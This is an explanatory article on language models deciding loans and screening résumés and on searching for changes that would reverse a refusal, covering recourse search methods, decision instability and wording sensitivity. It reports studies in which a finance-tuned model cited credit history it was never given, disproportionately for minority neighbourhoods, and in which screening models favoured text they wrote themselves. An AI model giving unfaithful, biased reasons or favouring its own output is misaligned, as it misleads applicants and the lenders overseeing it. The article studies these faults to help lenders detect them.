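A language model could make the decision, search for changes that would reverse it, or describe a tested change in plain words, and each of these jobs needs different checks.

| Job | What can go wrong | Check |
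|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | The same facts get different answers | Repeat the decision, vary the wording, and test again after every update |
| Searching for changes | Proposals fail, or ask for something the person can't do | Enforce the limits with ordinary code and run the decision on every proposal |
| Putting a tested change into words | The text drops an amount or a condition | Turn the text back into figures and compare them with the tested change |

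Searching for changes that would get an applicant approved is the easiest of the model's jobs to check, because bad proposals do no harm if the lender tests them all. Errors in wording are easier to overlook. Suppose tests show that the applicant would be approved with no missed payments, an income of at least $40,000 and savings of at least $10,000. A model asked to phrase this kindly might tell her to keep strengthening her payment record, which leaves out every figure. The lender could avoid this by putting the figures in a fixed sentence and letting the model write only the text around it.

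The lender also shouldn't rely on the model that made a decision to explain it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited language models that judged mortgage applications. One Llama model adapted for finance cited credit history disproportionately for applications from minority neighbourhoods, although its prompt contained no credit information. Other models relied more on the category "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to check or change.

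### Searching with a language model

Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, used a language model to search for changes and an ordinary classifier to make the decisions. The method, ReCo-MCTS, builds a tree of altered applications that starts from the original. Each round has four steps:

1. Move down the tree from the original, choosing at each branch the version with the highest value of W/N + √2 × √(log N_parent / N).
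2. Ask the language model for five sets of edits to the chosen version. The prompt lists the permitted changes and the results of recent attempts.
3. Reject proposals that break the rules, such as those that alter a fixed feature or more than five features in total. Run the classifier on the rest and score them.
4. Add each score to the record of every version on the path back to the original.

N is how many scores a version has received, W is their total, and N_parent is the count for the version above it. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The score itself is

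g(p) × (p + 0.5 × closeness + 0.5 × simplicity + 0.2 × novelty) / 2.2

Here p is the classifier's estimated probability of approval. Closeness is higher when the change is smaller, simplicity when it affects fewer features, and novelty when it is unlike the valid changes already found. The factor g(p) is about 0.12 when p is 0.3 and 0.88 when p is 0.7, so an easy change that probably won't work gets a low score.

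Each search used 30 calls to the language model, which allowed up to 150 proposals. Tabei ran searches for 400 people from three credit datasets and one income dataset, mostly with GLM-5.3. The table compares the results with those of DiCE, the older method that offers several options. The Qwen row uses a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B, with the same settings as the first row.

| Method | People with an option | Options per person | Features changed | Classifier runs | Seconds |
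|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCo-MCTS, up to three features per edit | 395 | 75.2 | 4.2 | 127 | 232 |
| ReCo-MCTS, one feature per edit | 387 | 52.5 | 2.8 | 121 | 159 |
| ReCo-MCTS with Qwen | 291 | 22.3 | 3.7 | 65 | 73 |
| DiCE | 398 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 10,000 | 1 |

Few applicants would want 75 options, and many of these differ only by a moderate step in one number. DiCE helped slightly more people, changed half as many features and took about a second, so it looks like the better choice for decisions made by an ordinary classifier.

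The comparison changes if a language model makes the decisions, because each decision then requires a model call. DiCE would need 10,000 calls per applicant, and it returned nothing when Tabei limited it to 1,000 runs. ReCo-MCTS would need about 157, counting both the search and the decisions. But Tabei didn't test this arrangement, and a language model that answers only "approve" or "refuse" wouldn't show whether the search was getting closer to an approval.

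Success also depends heavily on which language model runs the search. On the home-equity data, the search succeeded for 96 of 100 people with GLM-5.3 but for only 15 with Qwen.

### When the rule comes from examples in the prompt

A lender can also use a language model without training it on loans, by putting past applications and their outcomes in the prompt and asking the model to decide a new case. This is called *in-context learning*. The decision rule then depends on the examples, so replacing last year's cases with this year's can change the rule just as retraining would.

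Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, proved a limit on how large a change such a model can require. With probability at least 1 − q, the best change r satisfies

‖r‖² ≤ 2 ln(4/q) × [A + B/N + C × √(ln(2d/q) / M) + smaller terms]

- M is the number of examples in the lender's prompt.
- N is the number of examples in each prompt used to train the model.
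- d is the number of features.
- A, B and C depend on the true rule and on how the features vary.

As M and N grow, the bracket shrinks towards A, its value for an ordinary linear rule. The best change also approaches the one the linear rule would require. A lender can't change N once the model is trained, but it can add examples to the prompt, and will need more of them if applications have many features.

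The proof makes strong assumptions. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a much simpler version of the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text. The features follow a bell curve, and the outcomes are an exact linear function of them. Under these assumptions, two long lists of examples would produce nearly the same rule and so nearly the same advice. The proof doesn't show that a commercial language model with 32 examples would behave this way.

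Dong and colleagues also built a search method, ASR-ICL, that needs only the model's decisions. It tries changes to at most five features at a time and increasingly picks the features that have helped most. With 32 examples of Australian credit decisions, it needed an average of 27 to 72 decisions per person, depending on the model, with a limit of 150. It found a valid change for 99% of people when GPT-4o made the decisions and for 79% when Qwen3 4B did. With Qwen3 4B, a search over all features at once found a valid change for everyone, so the 21% that ASR-ICL missed did have recourse, but the changes were about four times as large.

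The order of the examples can also affect the results. On the COMPAS data with Qwen3 4B, ASR-ICL found valid changes for everyone when all the examples with one outcome came first, but for only half when those with the other outcome came first. With TabPFN, a model built for tables, it found valid changes for everyone in either order. When Dong and colleagues drew new sets of examples at random, average success and cost barely changed. But they ran a new search with each set, so these averages don't show whether the advice given to one person would still work with different examples.

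### Applications written in free text

An application may include a letter, and nobody can write a complete menu of edits to a letter. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, offer a way to find out which ideas in a text affect a model's decisions:

1. Record the model's decisions on a collection of texts.
2. Have the model list concepts that distinguish the texts it classified differently, and label each text with them.
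3. Have the model rewrite a text so that one concept supports a particular decision more or less strongly. Accept the rewrite only if that concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, forming a chain.
4. Use the labelled texts to estimate a causal graph that links the concepts to one another and to the decision.

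In one example, a patient describes a strong headache that gets worse in the light. To weaken the evidence for migraine, the rewrite omits the effect of light and states that the headache began that morning.

The researchers tested this on three models. When the models chose between three diagnoses, the concepts that the graph linked directly to the decision predicted it correctly 63% to 67% of the time, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of concepts. For film reviews, the figures were 80% to 84% and 75% to 78%. These gains are modest. The same model also wrote, labelled and checked the rewrites, so its checks could miss its own mistakes.

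The graph describes how a model treats texts in general and contains no advice for any one person. The acceptance test also doesn't require the decision to change. A lender could use such a graph to choose which parts of a letter to vary, but it would still have to run the decision on each new version.

It would also have to check whether each edit describes a change the applicant could make in real life, because only those edits count as recourse. Suppose the invented applicant's letter mentions that her employer cut her hours, and the model approves her once that sentence is gone. The edit is valid, but she could follow it only by hiding a fact.

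### What is a stable decision?

A change either works or doesn't under a fixed scoring rule, but its validity under a language model depends on how often the model would approve the changed application, since the prompt, the wording and the model itself may all vary.

Some models give different outputs for the same input. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) repeated financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Different outputs can still contain the same decision, so an applicant's result may change less often than that figure suggests. In a loan-approval test, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that some models' answers varied even when the applicant and the wording stayed the same, while two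 Gemma models' answers varied mainly with the applicant.

Hiring decisions can vary in the same way. *Thought Branches* (2025) ran each of a set of résumé prompts 100 times. On eight prompts chosen because the answers varied, the model recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. Because of that selection, the results don't show how common such variation is. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) defines a close call as a request that the model approves in 25% to 75% of repeated decisions. An applicant who follows advice to make the smallest change that works is likely to become a close call.

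Searching adds to the problem because it keeps any change that happens to pass. If a search tries 100 poor changes and the model approves each of them 5% of the time, about five will pass a single test. The lender should therefore retest the changes it plans to report. Suppose its model approves an applicant half the time if they score 10 on the old rule, and 95% of the time if they score 11. If the lender requires at least nine approvals in ten new runs, a plan that just reaches 10 has about a 1% chance of passing, while the clean record, which reaches 11, has a 91% chance.

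Measuring the effect of wording requires rewording the prompt, not just repeating it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite consumer-finance complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social backgrounds. Three systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, two versions of the same complaint got different answers on whether to pay money. These rates are low, but the prompt stated that only about 3% of complaints end in payment. Changes to relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changes in style, so the systems were mostly responding to relevant facts. Some rewrites altered facts by mistake, but the disagreement persisted among the rewrites in which two other models found no such errors.

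Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found much larger effects with small models and invented candidates. They changed the layout, length, structure or polish of résumés without changing the qualifications. This changed the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, although the measure also counts ties that became preferences. The most accurate model ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its results still changed.

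There is also some evidence of stability. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) got similar overall results with three versions of its prompts. But overall results can stay the same while individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions can offset each other. In Mayne and colleagues' test with 50 wordings, the decisions that changed were those near the boundary.

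Switching to another model may matter more. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés. Such disagreement between models is called model multiplicity. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for successive versions of one model in lending or hiring. A lender could measure the effect of a version change itself by saving every profile it has told someone to aim for and running them all through the new version before adopting it.

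A lender that rents its model may have no choice about updates, which strengthens the case for a binding promise. If the promise states the required payment record, income and savings, an ordinary program can check whether the applicant has met those requirements. If she has, she would get the loan without another assessment by the language model.

### Better wording, same candidate

A search that is allowed to change the wording of an application can find changes that work without improving anything. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this with 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widely used. Each model wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the person's, picking the one it judged stronger.

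The researchers measured self-preference as the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the person's. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found that this difference was 67% to 82% for the larger models. At 82%, a model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when human judges thought the person's was better. When models only polished the existing summaries, the preference was weaker but still present in most models.

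Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each round had five candidates, each with one human-written and one model-written résumé, competing for four interview places. Depending on the occupation, résumés written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. These models are now out of date, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Having the employer's model rewrite a summary makes nobody better at the job, but it would look like excellent recourse. It is valid, takes minutes and changes no facts, so a search for the smallest change would probably find it early. It may stop working when the employer changes models, though, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

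Calling this gaming is a little unfair to a good candidate who writes badly, or to one whose rivals have all used the tool. The employer is better placed to fix the problem. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its self-preference from 82% to 61%, and letting two small models vote alongside it cut the figure to 30%. However, two weak models can also outvote a stronger one when the stronger one is right.

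Another option is to rewrite every application in one plain style before the decision. In Priest's tests, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels by 94% and between social backgrounds by 87%, and barely changed its response to facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it didn't make individual decisions more stable.

A lender searching for recourse should therefore change only the facts and keep the wording fixed. It can test changes in wording separately. If rewording alone reverses a refusal, the lender has found a fault in its own system, and the applicant has grounds to contest the decision.
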